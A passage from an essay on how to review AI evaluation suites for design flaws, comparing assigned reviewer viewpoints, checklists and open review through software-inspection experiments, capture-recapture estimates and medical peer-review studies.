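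**The domain practitioner** is a pharmacist who talks to the public every day. Before looking at the suite, the pharmacist writes ten realistic conversations in which someone tries to get help with misusing a drug, then searches the suite for the request closest to each one. In the pharmacist's conversations, people lead up to the dangerous question in stages, and each question sounds reasonable by itself. All 600 requests in the suite are single, blunt messages, so a model could refuse every one and still comply in a longer conversation.

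**The decision maker** has to approve the chat service. This reviewer drafts the approval, states which failures the company couldn't accept, and works out the worst set of results that would still pass. A model could comply with 30 of the 100 overdose requests, refuse the other 570 requests in the test, and score exactly 95%. That would be unacceptable in a pharmacy, however well the model handles weapons and fraud. A separate minimum score for each area would prevent this.

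These flaws were chosen to fit the scenarios, so the example is not evidence that real reviewers would find them. Some flaws can also be found without a scenario. A checklist question about harmless requests would quickly reveal the test taker's flaw, if someone had thought to include it. The scenarios are meant to help reviewers find problems that nobody has thought to list.

Specialists have a harder time matching general reviewers with five viewpoints than with three, because four of the five specialists are now outside their own class for any given flaw. If each specialist has a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw in their own class and a 0.2 chance outside it, five specialists find a covered flaw with probability 0.795, compared with 0.832 for five general reviewers. To match the general reviewers, the specialists would need a chance of about 0.24 outside their own class, or about 0.59 within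 it. An organizer should therefore add a viewpoint only if it is likely to reveal flaws that the others would miss.

The suite has one more flaw, which falls outside every specialist's assigned class. The makers copied 150 of the requests from a list published two years earlier, and developers may have trained their models to refuse those requests. None of the five scenarios involves comparing the requests with other collections. If each specialist still has a 0.2 chance of noticing the flaw, the team has a 0.672 chance of finding it. Adding a general reviewer with a 0.3 chance, as Parnas and Weiss might have done, raises this to 0.771. Once someone has found the flaw, the organizer can update the construct specialist's scenario with a question about where the requests came from. Laitenberger and Atkinson expect most scenarios to come from adapting earlier ones in light of experience.

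## How can two review methods be compared fairly?

In the pharmacy example, the organizer knew every flaw because the suite and its flaws were invented together. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real evaluation suite. Anyone who compares two review methods has to work from an incomplete list, and where that list comes from can affect which method looks better.

### Where the list of flaws comes from

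Researchers can plant the flaws themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers, based on a taxonomy of 62 types that includes construct validity problems. The first batch of errors was so basic that AI models found them easily, and the benchmark couldn't be used to distinguish good reviewers from better ones. Software engineers had the same problem decades ago. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1984 argument that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones.

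A planted flaw may also not be a real flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026), which puts flaws into the designs of published machine learning experiments, has a good check for this. Reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they learn what the flaw was and rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If they often prefer the altered design, the flaw probably doesn't belong on the list of planted flaws.

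Natural flaws are more realistic, but a list of them takes longer to compile. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, suggests adding the defects that turn up later in development and maintenance to those found in the inspection. This still leaves out defects that nobody found. Another problem with AI evaluations is that reviewers may have already read about the famous flaws, such as τ-bench giving points to an agent that does nothing.

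In the NASA experiment on perspective-based reading, which used the cash machine document, the researchers put back real defects, according to Briand and colleagues. People had made these defects while writing the documents or had found them in later phases of development. Such defects are realistic and their number is known, but they include only defects that somebody had already caught.

A third kind of list relies on a paper's own authors to confirm the flaws. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoCoReviewBench* that human peer reviews cover only some of a paper's problems and sometimes contain mistakes, so they use the discussions between reviewers, authors and meta-reviewers to filter out unreliable criticisms. But authors probably admit to a missing error bar more readily than they admit that their benchmark measures the wrong thing, so this kind of list may contain too few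 design flaws.

An incomplete list also distorts the count of false alarms. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, counted every reported defect that wasn't on their list as a false alarm, though they acknowledged that some of these might be real. They kept the list unchanged to compare their results with earlier experiments. A method that finds unusual flaws would score poorly under this rule.

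### Time, practice and grading

Reviewers should have the same amount of time under each method, including the time they spend reading instructions. Otherwise they may find more flaws with one method only because they spent longer on it. When 30 students reviewed software requirements in a study by Regnell and colleagues, their reading times ranged from 88 to 306 minutes. For AI reviewers, the equivalent of time is the number of calls to the model. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) compared a team of three AI agents with a single agent, and also ran the single agent three times to match the team's number of calls.

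Practice is harder to equalize. In the NASA experiment, every developer reviewed two documents in the usual way and then, two days later, learned a viewpoint and used it on two others. The researchers didn't reverse the order for half of the group, because people who have just learned a new procedure can't easily go back to working without it. Comparing each person's results under both methods makes good use of a small group, but any benefit from practice counted in favour of the new method. Regnell and colleagues avoided this by giving each student one document and one viewpoint. That design needs more people, because differences in skill no longer cancel out.

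Graders shouldn't know which method produced a report, and they need to read what the report claims. In Liu's study, most of the apparent false alarms from one AI team quoted a sentence that was wrong, but the sentence violated a different requirement from the one the agent was checking.

To measure false alarms properly, researchers need material they know is sound. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Dycke and Gurevych that started from 133 accepted papers. They made 391 edits that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 that left the science intact. A reviewer who detects flaws should object more often to the first kind of edit than to the second.

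A fair comparison of two review methods has to check whether the reported flaws are real, not just count them. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers told language models how many errors to expect in a passage. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.58 to 0.99 when the score depended on the number of errors reported. But the model got no better at identifying the errors, and its score stayed at 0.20 when its descriptions had to match the real ones.

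### Teams that never meet

Most organizations use several reviewers, so researchers want to know what a team finds, but real teams are expensive to study. The NASA researchers' first run used 12 developers, who each cost more than $1,000 for two days. Teams of three would have given four results, two for each method. Instead, the developers worked alone, which gave six results for each method, and the researchers later combined their findings to simulate teams.

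Six people can form 20 different teams of three, or eight if each of three viewpoints is assigned to two people and every team needs one of each. Averaging over all the teams keeps the result from depending on a lucky combination. But each person belongs to half of the teams, so the teams' results are far from independent, and an ordinary significance test would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The NASA researchers used a permutation test instead. They divided the 12 people into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways and counted how many divisions produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

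Simulated teams leave out discussion. That may not matter much for software requirements, since Regnell and colleagues list three earlier experiments in which teams lost about as many defects in meetings as they gained. They add that people also hold meetings to reach agreement, share knowledge and make decisions.

Discussion could matter more for design flaws. Suppose one reviewer of τ-bench notices that the scorer checks only the database, and another notices that many of the tasks should leave it unchanged. Neither has found the flaw, but they would probably find it within minutes of talking to each other. A simulated team would miss it because its members never talk. It also keeps every member's false alarms, some of which a real team would drop after discussion.

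### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is called *capture-recapture*, and it works for flaws too. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the version for two proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975. If a text has *N* errors and the two readers find shares *p* and *q* of them, they find about *a* = *pN* and *b* = *qN* errors. If they work independently, they have about *c* = *pqN* in common. Then

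*ab* / *c* = (*pN* × *qN*) / (*pqN*) = *N*.

If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, get the same answer from a two-by-two table. Both reviewers found six flaws, only the first found another six, and only the second found another four, so the estimated number that both missed is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4.

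The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared flaws. With five shared flaws instead of six, it would be 24 flaws, with seven still to find. With seven shared flaws, it would be about 17, with two still to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's correction for small samples. In the original example, it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. The correction reduces bias, but the estimate remains uncertain because there is so little data.

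The method also assumes that reviewers report only real flaws, that graders can recognize the same flaw in different words, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. The last assumption is usually false. When some flaws are obvious, both reviewers find them, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Briand and colleagues tested this on the NASA data from reviewers who used their usual method, and found that the simple estimate had a median error of about −45% for pairs of reviewers, so a document with 20 defects would typically seem to have 11. They advise using at least four reviewers and a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

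Assigned viewpoints can cause the opposite error. If they work as intended, reviewers find different flaws, and the small overlap makes the formula overestimate how many flaws remain. The table shows both errors for invented pairs of reviewers and a suite with 20 flaws. Each open reviewer has a 0.9 chance of finding each of the 10 easy flaws and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the 10 hard ones. Each specialist's class contains a different half of the flaws, and the specialist has a 0.7 chance of finding each flaw inside it and a 0.1 chance of finding each flaw outside it.

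| | Open reviewers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 10 | 8 |
| Found by both | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Found by the pair | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| True detection rate | 59% | 73% |
| Estimated number of flaws | 12.2 | 45.7 |
| Detection rate based on the estimate | 97% | 32% |

The specialists do better, but using each pair's own estimate as the denominator would make them look far worse. A fair comparison therefore needs one list of flaws for both methods. The size of the error is hard to predict because different viewpoints don't always reduce overlap. Regnell and colleagues found that reviewers using three different viewpoints mostly found the same defects.

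Checking a model's assumptions may not help much, because Thelin and Runeson (2000), in *Robust estimations of fault content with capture-recapture and detection profile estimators*, found no link between how well the data fit those assumptions and how accurate the estimate was. Padberg considers capture-recapture too unreliable for practical use, and prefers overestimates to underestimates because reinspecting a good document does less harm than passing a bad one. Low overlap is still a useful warning that the list may be incomplete, as long as nobody treats the estimate as a count.

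### When finding more flaws costs more

A method that finds more flaws may also raise more false alarms, which take time to investigate. Liu combines the two in a formula for the expected cost of errors at each point that a reviewer checks:

*E* = *p*(1 − *H*)*w*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *p*)*F* *w*<sub>F</sub>.

Here *p* is the share of checked points that have a flaw, *H* is the detection rate, and *F* is the share of sound points that the reviewer flags. *w*<sub>M</sub> is the penalty for a missed flaw, and *w*<sub>F</sub> is the penalty for a false alarm.

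Liu had a small AI model, Qwen3.5 9B, check computer-generated credit memos against six written requirements. A single agent caught 61.3% of the defects and flagged 16.0% of the sound points. A team of three agents, each with two of the requirements, caught 73.3% and flagged 25.4%. Suppose these rates hold where 5% of points have a flaw, and that a miss costs as much as ten false alarms. For every 1,000 points:

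| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaws (of 50) | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| False alarms (on 950 sound points) | 152 | 241 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 346 | 375 |

The team catches six more flaws, but its errors do more harm in total because sound points, which can trigger false alarms, are so much more common than flawed ones. If a miss were 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the team's errors would do less harm than the other method's. The choice of method therefore depends on the consequences of missing a flaw, which differ between a leaderboard and a decision to release a dangerous model.

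The formula leaves out the cost of the review itself, and it works only with a fixed set of points to check. An open reviewer can object to anything, so *F* has no natural denominator. Researchers can instead add up the harm from missed flaws and false alarms for each suite.

### A trial for AI evaluations

A trial could compare open review, checklist review and assigned viewpoints on, say, 12 evaluation suites with about ten known design flaws each. For each method, three people would review each suite, for a total of 108 reviews. If each person reviewed two suites using the same method, the trial would need 54 people, and nobody would carry habits from one method to another.

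Some of the flaws should be natural, preferably from suites too new for reviewers to have read about their problems. The organizers would plant the others, for instance by removing all the harmless requests from a safety suite or changing a scorer to accept empty answers. They would have to change the paper, code and transcripts to match, or reviewers could find the flaw by noticing the inconsistency. They should also make harmless changes, to measure false alarms. The people who plant the flaws and the people who write the checklist and reading scenarios shouldn't see each other's work.

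All three groups need the same mix of expertise. If only the viewpoint group includes a pharmacist, the trial can't separate the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of knowing about drugs. Everyone should also get the same materials, total time and length of training.

Grading would be the hardest part. Someone can usually demonstrate a software fault by running the program or pointing to two requirements that contradict each other. Liu could have a program confirm every defect in the credit memos because they were all internal inconsistencies, and left out omissions and matters of judgement. Many validity flaws are of the kinds Liu left out. Whether one exists can depend on the claim, how people define the construct, and evidence that nobody has collected. A grader can confirm the flaw in τ-bench by running an agent that does nothing, but no such test will settle whether note-taking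 is part of what ARC-AGI-3 should measure.

The organizers can reduce this problem by fixing the claim for each suite in advance. They can also ask reviewers to state what else could explain a good score and what result would show it. An assistant would rewrite the reports in a standard form, since a report full of test cases would give away the reviewer's viewpoint. Two graders who don't know which method produced each report would then rate each complaint as valid, ambiguous or invalid, running a demonstration where they can. If they confirm a flaw that wasn't on the list, they should add it and grade all the reports again. The organizers should report the results both with ambiguous complaints counted as flaws and with them counted as false alarms.

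The trial would produce 1,080 records of a reviewer finding or missing a flaw, but these aren't 1,080 independent observations. Some reviewers are better than others, some suites are harder, and some flaws are obvious to everyone. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, allows for part of this by grouping its results by error. A model for this trial could include all three sources of variation:

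log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *m* + *r* + *s* + *f*,

where *P* is the chance that a particular reviewer finds a particular flaw, *m* depends on the method, and *r*, *s* and *f* are random effects for the reviewer, the suite and the flaw. The effect of the method should also be free to vary between suites, because a method might help with safety suites and do nothing for mathematics tests.

Researchers could compare the simulated teams suite by suite. If the difference between two methods' detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across suites, the average difference over 12 suites would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The trial could therefore detect a large advantage for assigned viewpoints, but it would probably miss a five-point advantage.

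## Do assigned viewpoints find more flaws in controlled experiments?

There appears to be no published trial of assigned viewpoints on AI evaluation suites like the one just described. The closest controlled evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers ran at least 12 experiments between the mid-1990s and 2004 that compared assigned viewpoints or scenarios with other ways of reviewing requirements, design diagrams or code. The results conflict, and they vary considerably with what the reviewers read, what the researchers compared the method with, and who ran the experiment.

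### Scenarios for classes of fault

In the 1995 experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, 48 graduate students formed 16 teams of three. Each team inspected both the cruise control and the water level documents, using open review, a checklist or the three scenarios for classes of fault. The students read alone for up to two hours and then met to draw up a joint list. Porter and Votta's repeat of the experiment used 18 developers from the telecommunications company Lucent. Porter and Votta published every team's detection rate from both experiments, and the averages are:

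| | Open review | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (32 inspections) | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals (12 inspections) | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Porter and Votta report an improvement from 21% to 38% for professionals and from 35% to 51% for students. The lower figure in each pair combines open review with checklists. The professionals did worse with a checklist than without one, so combining the two makes scenarios look better than they do against open review alone.

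The professional result also depends on only four inspections with scenarios, two of them by the same team. The four inspections found 27% to 55% of the faults, while the four open reviews found 19% to 29%. The difference between methods was statistically significant, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Practice is a possible explanation. Teams that had used scenarios couldn't go back to another method, so 11 of the 15 inspections with scenarios took place in the second round. But some teams also used open review or a checklist in that round, and detection rates did not differ significantly between rounds in either group.

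The meetings added nothing on balance. Professional teams found an extra 5.0% of the faults while meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Reviewers may sometimes have dropped a real fault because the others talked them out of it or because they couldn't reconstruct it.

Three European groups repeated the experiment with the same two documents. Regnell and colleagues summarize what they found:

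- At Bari, 30 students did not do significantly better with scenarios than with open review or a checklist.
- At Linköping, 24 students did not do significantly better with scenarios than with a checklist. The researchers there had added faults to the original list.
- At Strathclyde, 50 students did significantly better with scenarios than with a checklist on the cruise control document, but not on the water level document.

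In 1999 Hayes combined these three experiments with the original and the Lucent repeat. The combined effect favoured scenarios, but the results varied too much for the average to be a good guide to any one experiment. Hayes suggested that the American reviewers knew the documents' formal notation better and were more familiar with cruise control, which was more common in American cars.

The explanation about cars fits the Strathclyde result badly. If European students struggled because they didn't know cruise control, scenarios should have helped them least on the cruise control document, but it was the only one where scenarios helped significantly. The explanation about notation is more plausible, because someone still learning to read a table of system states may have little attention left for a new review procedure.

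### The NASA experiment

At NASA, Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading, in which reviewers read as designers, testers or users instead of following scenarios for classes of fault. Twelve developers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others in the main run in June 1995. They reviewed "generic" requirements for a cash machine and a parking garage, and requirements from NASA's own work on flight dynamics.

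The team figures are for simulated teams, and each cell gives the detection rate with the usual method, then with viewpoints:

| Run and documents | Individuals | Teams of three | *p* for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 20.6% → 24.9% | 44.3% → 52.9% | .066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 13.6% → 13.4% | 30.1% → 31.3% | .434 |
| 1995, generic | 24.6% → 32.1% | 48.2% → 62.4% | .0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% → 51.2% | 79.3% → 85.3% | .039 |

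Teams did better with assigned viewpoints every time, though in the pilot the difference on NASA documents was negligible. Practice may have inflated these gains, since everyone used the usual method on Monday and a viewpoint on Wednesday. No group used the usual method on both days, so the effect of practice can't be measured. The developers got no feedback on their Monday results, which may have limited what they learned.

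The reading order within each day also matters. On Monday the developers read the generic document second, when they may have been tired, and on Wednesday they read it first. Tiredness would therefore make the advantage of viewpoints look larger on generic documents and smaller on NASA documents. In both runs the gain was larger on the generic documents, and Basili and colleagues accept that tiredness may partly explain this.

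The testing conditions seem to have made more difference than the method did. Between the pilot and the main run, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, added training on them and moved the developers from their own desks to a classroom. Teams using the usual method found 30% of the defects in NASA documents in the pilot and 79% in the main run. That 49-point rise is much larger than the six-point advantage of viewpoints in the main run, but the two runs had different participants, and the researchers had also revised the documents.

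Assigned viewpoints can help a team find more defects because each member finds more or because the members find different ones. The 1995 figures for generic documents allow a rough separation of these two effects. If readers find defects independently and all defects are equally easy to find, raising each reader's rate from 24.6% to 32.1% raises the rate for a team of three from about 57% to 69%, a gain of 11.5 points. The actual gain was 14.2 points. The calculation overestimates the rates for both kinds of team, since real defects differ in difficulty, but it suggests that most of the gain came from better individual reading. This fits poorly with the theory behind the method, which predicts wider coverage from a team even if its members are no better individually. It also makes the order problem more serious, because practice would also improve individual reading.

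Later experiments with students used the same generic documents. Regnell and colleagues report that reviewers with assigned viewpoints did better than open reviewers at Kaiserslautern, with 51 students, and at Maryland in 1998, with 66. In the Maryland experiment, viewpoints helped reviewers with little or moderate experience but did not significantly help those with a lot. The viewpoint group also found fewer defects per hour, so an organizer with a fixed budget might get more from adding open reviewers than from using scenarios.

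More instructions don't necessarily help. In Trondheim, 48 students used either the NASA version of the scenarios or one with fuller directions on how to apply them. The students with fuller directions took longer, reported fewer possible defects and did not have a significantly higher detection rate.

### Do different viewpoints find different defects?

Regnell and colleagues tested the theory more directly. They assigned ten students to each of the three viewpoints, and half of each group read the cash machine document while the other half read the parking garage document. The results can show whether readers with different viewpoints find different defects, but not whether viewpoints work better than open review or a checklist, because no student used either method.

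The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them or which ones they found. On the parking garage document, the students found 24 of the 30 listed defects. Ten of these were found by at least one reader from every viewpoint, and only three were found from just one viewpoint.

Regnell and colleagues also published which student found which defect, so their data allow a more practical comparison between teams of three. For the parking garage document, 125 possible teams have one reader from each viewpoint, and 30 have three readers who share a viewpoint. Both kinds of team would find an average of 14.3 of the 30 defects.

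This result comes from only 15 students and one document, so the exact tie is partly luck. But teams that read as a designer, a tester and a user did no better than teams of, say, three testers. The scenarios may still have helped each student read more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

The corresponding data for the cash machine are less reliable. One table lists no defects for a student, but another shows that the same student found 13, more than anyone else in the experiment. The analysis of which viewpoints found which defects in that document therefore seems to have left this student out.

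Regnell and colleagues used a simulation to check whether 30 students were enough. They assumed that each viewpoint gave readers a higher chance of finding one third of the defects than of finding the rest, and concluded that their test would detect a difference of more than 0.3 between those chances. But the simulation used ten readers per viewpoint on each document, twice as many as the experiment had, so the real test was less sensitive than the simulation suggests. It could easily have missed a smaller difference, such as a 0.5 chance of finding defects in the viewpoint's own third and a 0.3 chance of finding the others.

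### Viewpoints against checklists

Some of the strongest evidence for viewpoints comes from Bosch Telecom in Germany. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes a 1998 study in which 60 of the company's developers reviewed code, in three runs of 20 people each. Every developer used a one-page checklist on one piece of code and a scenario on another, and the researchers varied the order, which avoids the main weakness of the NASA design. They found no sign that the first method affected results with the second.

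The developers then formed pairs. When they used scenarios, one member of each pair had read as a tester and written test cases. The other had read as a code analyst, working out what each function did and comparing that with the specification. The researchers examined what the readers had produced and confirmed that they had followed the scenarios.

Pairs found more defects with viewpoints than with the checklist in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. Laitenberger and colleagues report an average effect size (the difference divided by the spread in results) of 1.08, which is large by the usual standards. Their figure includes an adjustment for testing the same people twice. Without that adjustment or a correction for small samples, the three effects are 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06. Even the smallest would be useful in practice, though the second run on its own is weak evidence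 (*p* = .10).

The Bosch study also has weaknesses. Developers joined groups according to their schedules, not at random. When someone reported a defect that wasn't on the list, the researchers decided whether it was real, sometimes after consulting the programmer who had planted the defects. They then regraded everyone else's reports against the longer list. This is better than counting every unexpected finding as a false alarm, but it leaves more room for judgement.

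Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) tested the method on software design diagrams in another experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*. They trained 18 practitioners, most of whom had worked as programmers. Teams of three found 58% of the defects on average with viewpoints, 41% more than with a checklist, which implies that checklist teams found about 41% of the defects. Teams also spent less time per defect when they used viewpoints. None of the practitioners had taken part in an inspection before, and the researchers had to write the checklist from scratch because they couldn't find one for diagrams of this kind. A checklist that an organization had improved over several years might have performed better.

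A larger experiment on design diagrams found no advantage for assigned viewpoints. Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, assigned 38 students at Osaka University to viewpoints and 21 to a checklist in December 2001. Each student reviewed one of two systems, which had 15 planted defects. Individuals found 69% of the defects with viewpoints and 70% with the checklist, but simulated teams of three did better with the checklist.

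Students who used checklists seem to have found more defects each than those assigned viewpoints, although the individual percentages look equal. Viewpoint readers spent 51 minutes on average and needed about 10 minutes per defect, so they found about five defects each. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes and needed about six minutes per defect, so they found about ten each. Checklist readers received all the diagrams, whereas viewpoint readers received only those relevant to their role, so the 69% seems to be a share of the defects in the diagrams each viewpoint reader received.

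This could explain the team result even if the viewpoints themselves were not at fault. Only the "user" received the activity diagrams, and only the "implementer" received the component diagrams. These diagrams contained seven of the 15 defects. If each reader has a 70% chance of noticing a defect, one reader finds 70% of those seven on average, while three checklist readers working independently find 97%. The experiment shows that dividing up the material can make a team miss defects, but it is much weaker evidence about reading the same material from different viewpoints.

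The published analysis also makes the result look more certain than it is. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues combined the students into teams and the teams into groups, then made about 56 billion comparisons between groups for one system. Checklists won 98% of them. But all the comparisons reused the work of the same 30 students, so their number is almost no indication of how strong the evidence is.

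A later experiment with 54 undergraduates, *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004), found no significant difference between viewpoints and checklists on design documents. Teams that met found fewer defects overall than simulated teams but reported fewer false alarms. Earlier experiments that counted only defects would not have shown this benefit.

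### Why do the experiments disagree?

*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on the method and found no clear overall benefit for teams. On requirements documents, teams with viewpoints did better than teams using open review, but worse than teams using checklists. The paper also found strong signs of researcher bias. Ciolkowski, a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute in Kaiserslautern, had worked on the method before, as first author of the favourable Kaiserslautern experiment.

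Those two results for requirements suggest that checklists should beat open review. But in Porter and Votta's data, the students did about equally well with either, and the professionals did worse with a checklist. This may be because "checklist" and "open review" cover methods of very different quality. NASA's usual method, for instance, drew on concerns that its developers had collected over the years, somewhat like a checklist, but Regnell and colleagues classify it as open review.

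The 12 experiments can be grouped by what they compared and who ran them. In the table, "linked" means that at least one of the researchers had worked on the 1995 scenario experiment or the NASA experiment.

| Experiment | Material | Reviewers | Compared with | Linked? | Favoured viewpoints or scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland 1995 | Requirements | 48 students | Both | Yes | Yes |
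| Lucent | Requirements | 18 professionals | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Bari | Requirements | 30 students | Both | Yes | No clear difference |
| Strathclyde | Requirements | 50 students | Checklist | No | On one document of two |
| Linköping | Requirements | 24 students | Checklist | No | No clear difference |
| NASA | Requirements | 26 professionals | Usual method | Yes | Yes, clearly only in main run |
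| Kaiserslautern | Requirements | 51 students | Open review | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland 1998 | Requirements | 66 students | Open review | Yes | Yes |
| Bosch | Code | 60 professionals | Checklist | Yes | Yes |
| Practitioners' course | Design diagrams | 18 professionals | Checklist | Yes | Yes |
| Osaka | Design diagrams | 59 students | Checklist | No | No, checklist teams did better |
| 2004 experiment | Design documents | 54 students | Checklist | No | No clear difference |

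**The comparison method** explains some of the pattern. Viewpoints did better in all three experiments that compared them only with open review or the usual method, but they clearly did better in only four of the nine that included a checklist. This fits Ciolkowski's finding, although he analysed perspective-based reading, while many of the checklist experiments on requirements used scenarios for classes of fault.

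**The type of document** explains less, since studies of requirements and studies of design diagrams both had favourable and unfavourable results. The Bosch study is the only study in the table that tested code inspection. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite another code experiment, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in which a checklist did best. Checklists also did best in a collection they cite of 21 data sets from requirements inspections and 10 from code inspections, although its reviewers and documents may have differed in other ways.

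All four experiments with professionals favoured the new methods, but only three of the eight with students did. Training and experience may therefore matter. Professionals may find it easier to act out a role they have seen at work, and students may have to learn a notation and a review method at the same time. But among the professionals at NASA, years in the assigned role had little to do with how well people used it, and some of the less experienced developers seemed to learn the method better.

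**Who ran the experiment** is the hardest difference to dismiss. Seven of the eight experiments involving linked researchers favoured viewpoints or scenarios, and none of the other four clearly did. The comparison method can't explain this split, because it remains among the nine experiments that included a checklist. Four of the five linked experiments in that group were favourable, and none of the other four were, apart from the one document at Strathclyde. The use of professionals doesn't fully explain the split either, since three of the four linked experiments with students were favourable.

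Researchers can bias these experiments without being dishonest. The people who believe in a method often write both its scenarios and the checklist it is compared with, and they are likely to put more thought into the scenarios. In the 1995 experiment, the researchers also compiled the list of faults, which could favour the kinds of fault they had in mind when they wrote the scenarios. Researchers can also lose interest in a disappointing result and never publish it. Basili and colleagues used blind grading, but that doesn't prevent any of these problems.

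People who developed a method may also get better results because they teach it better, and a poorly taught method can fail even if it is sound. The experiments can't separate this explanation from bias. An organization that wants to adopt viewpoints without their developers' help has reason to expect less than the best results under either explanation.

### How far the results carry over to AI evaluations

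Software reviewers usually had something reliable to check against. The experiment at Bosch treated the specification as free of defects, and the one in Osaka treated the requirements the same way. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" have no such reference. A reviewer of an AI evaluation may therefore have to think of another explanation for a high score and judge whether it is plausible, an ability that none of these experiments measured.

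Most of the experiments didn't test real differences in expertise either. In the main NASA run, the researchers assigned developers to viewpoints at random, and in Regnell and colleagues' experiment at Lund, all the reviewers were fourth-year students with little industrial experience. The viewpoints were instructions given to people with similar training. A pharmacist, a measurement specialist and a programmer reviewing a medical safety suite would differ in knowledge as well as instructions, so the flaws they find might overlap much less than those the Lund students found. The experiments neither support nor rule out that advantage.

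Evaluation suites can also be much larger than the requirements documents in the main experiments, which were 16 to 31 pages long and could be read in about two hours. A suite can have thousands of items, plus code and transcripts, so reviewers can't all read everything. The Osaka result is a reason to be careful about how the material is divided. If only the person assigned to scoring gets the transcripts, nobody else can find a fault that shows up only there, however good the set of viewpoints is. Giving each important part to at least two reviewers would reduce this risk, but the team would cover less material.

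The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Most report the share of known defects that reviewers found. That measure suits software, where a mistaken complaint is often quick to dismiss, but a mistaken complaint about construct validity can take weeks to resolve or lead someone to discard a sound test.

The idea that seems most likely to carry over to AI evaluations is that people read more carefully when they have to produce something, as the Bosch and NASA developers did. Having such a task could help even where different viewpoints find the same flaws, as they did at Lund. But the experiments tested the task and the viewpoint together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare a group in which every reviewer does the same active task, such as writing a program that cheats on the evaluation, with a group in which the tasks differ.

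## How well do human experts find flaws in studies, questionnaires and tests?

Journal reviewers, survey designers and usability experts have no specification to check against, unlike most software reviewers. They have to judge whether a study supports its conclusion, a question measures an attitude, or a form will confuse the people who fill it in. This is closer than software review to what a reviewer of an AI evaluation does.

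### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers did no better when the researchers hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial with about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials, then sent them out one at a time over about a year. In the first report, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008).

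Three such reviewers working independently would together find at most about 64% of the errors, because some were harder to spot than others. Reviewers noticed biased randomization most often and were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

These counts may understate what the reviewers could have found, because some may have stopped looking once they had enough reason to reject the paper. One reviewer, who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. But early stopping can't explain all the misses. In the larger trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had much less reason to stop, yet fewer than 40%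 of them reported the biased randomization, and they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended rejection.

Reviewers can also reach the right verdict after finding only a few of the errors. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors. That may be enough for an editor deciding whether to accept a paper, but the makers of an evaluation suite usually want to repair it, so they need to know about the errors that reviewers miss. The large number of errors in these papers made the right verdict easier to reach. If a suite has only one serious flaw, a reviewer who misses it has no other reason to reject the suite.

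Training made a modest difference. Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a one-day workshop and mailed another a self-teaching package. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, about one more than the untrained reviewers. On the third paper, the trained groups found 3.18 and 3.37, compared with 2.71 for the untrained reviewers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons.

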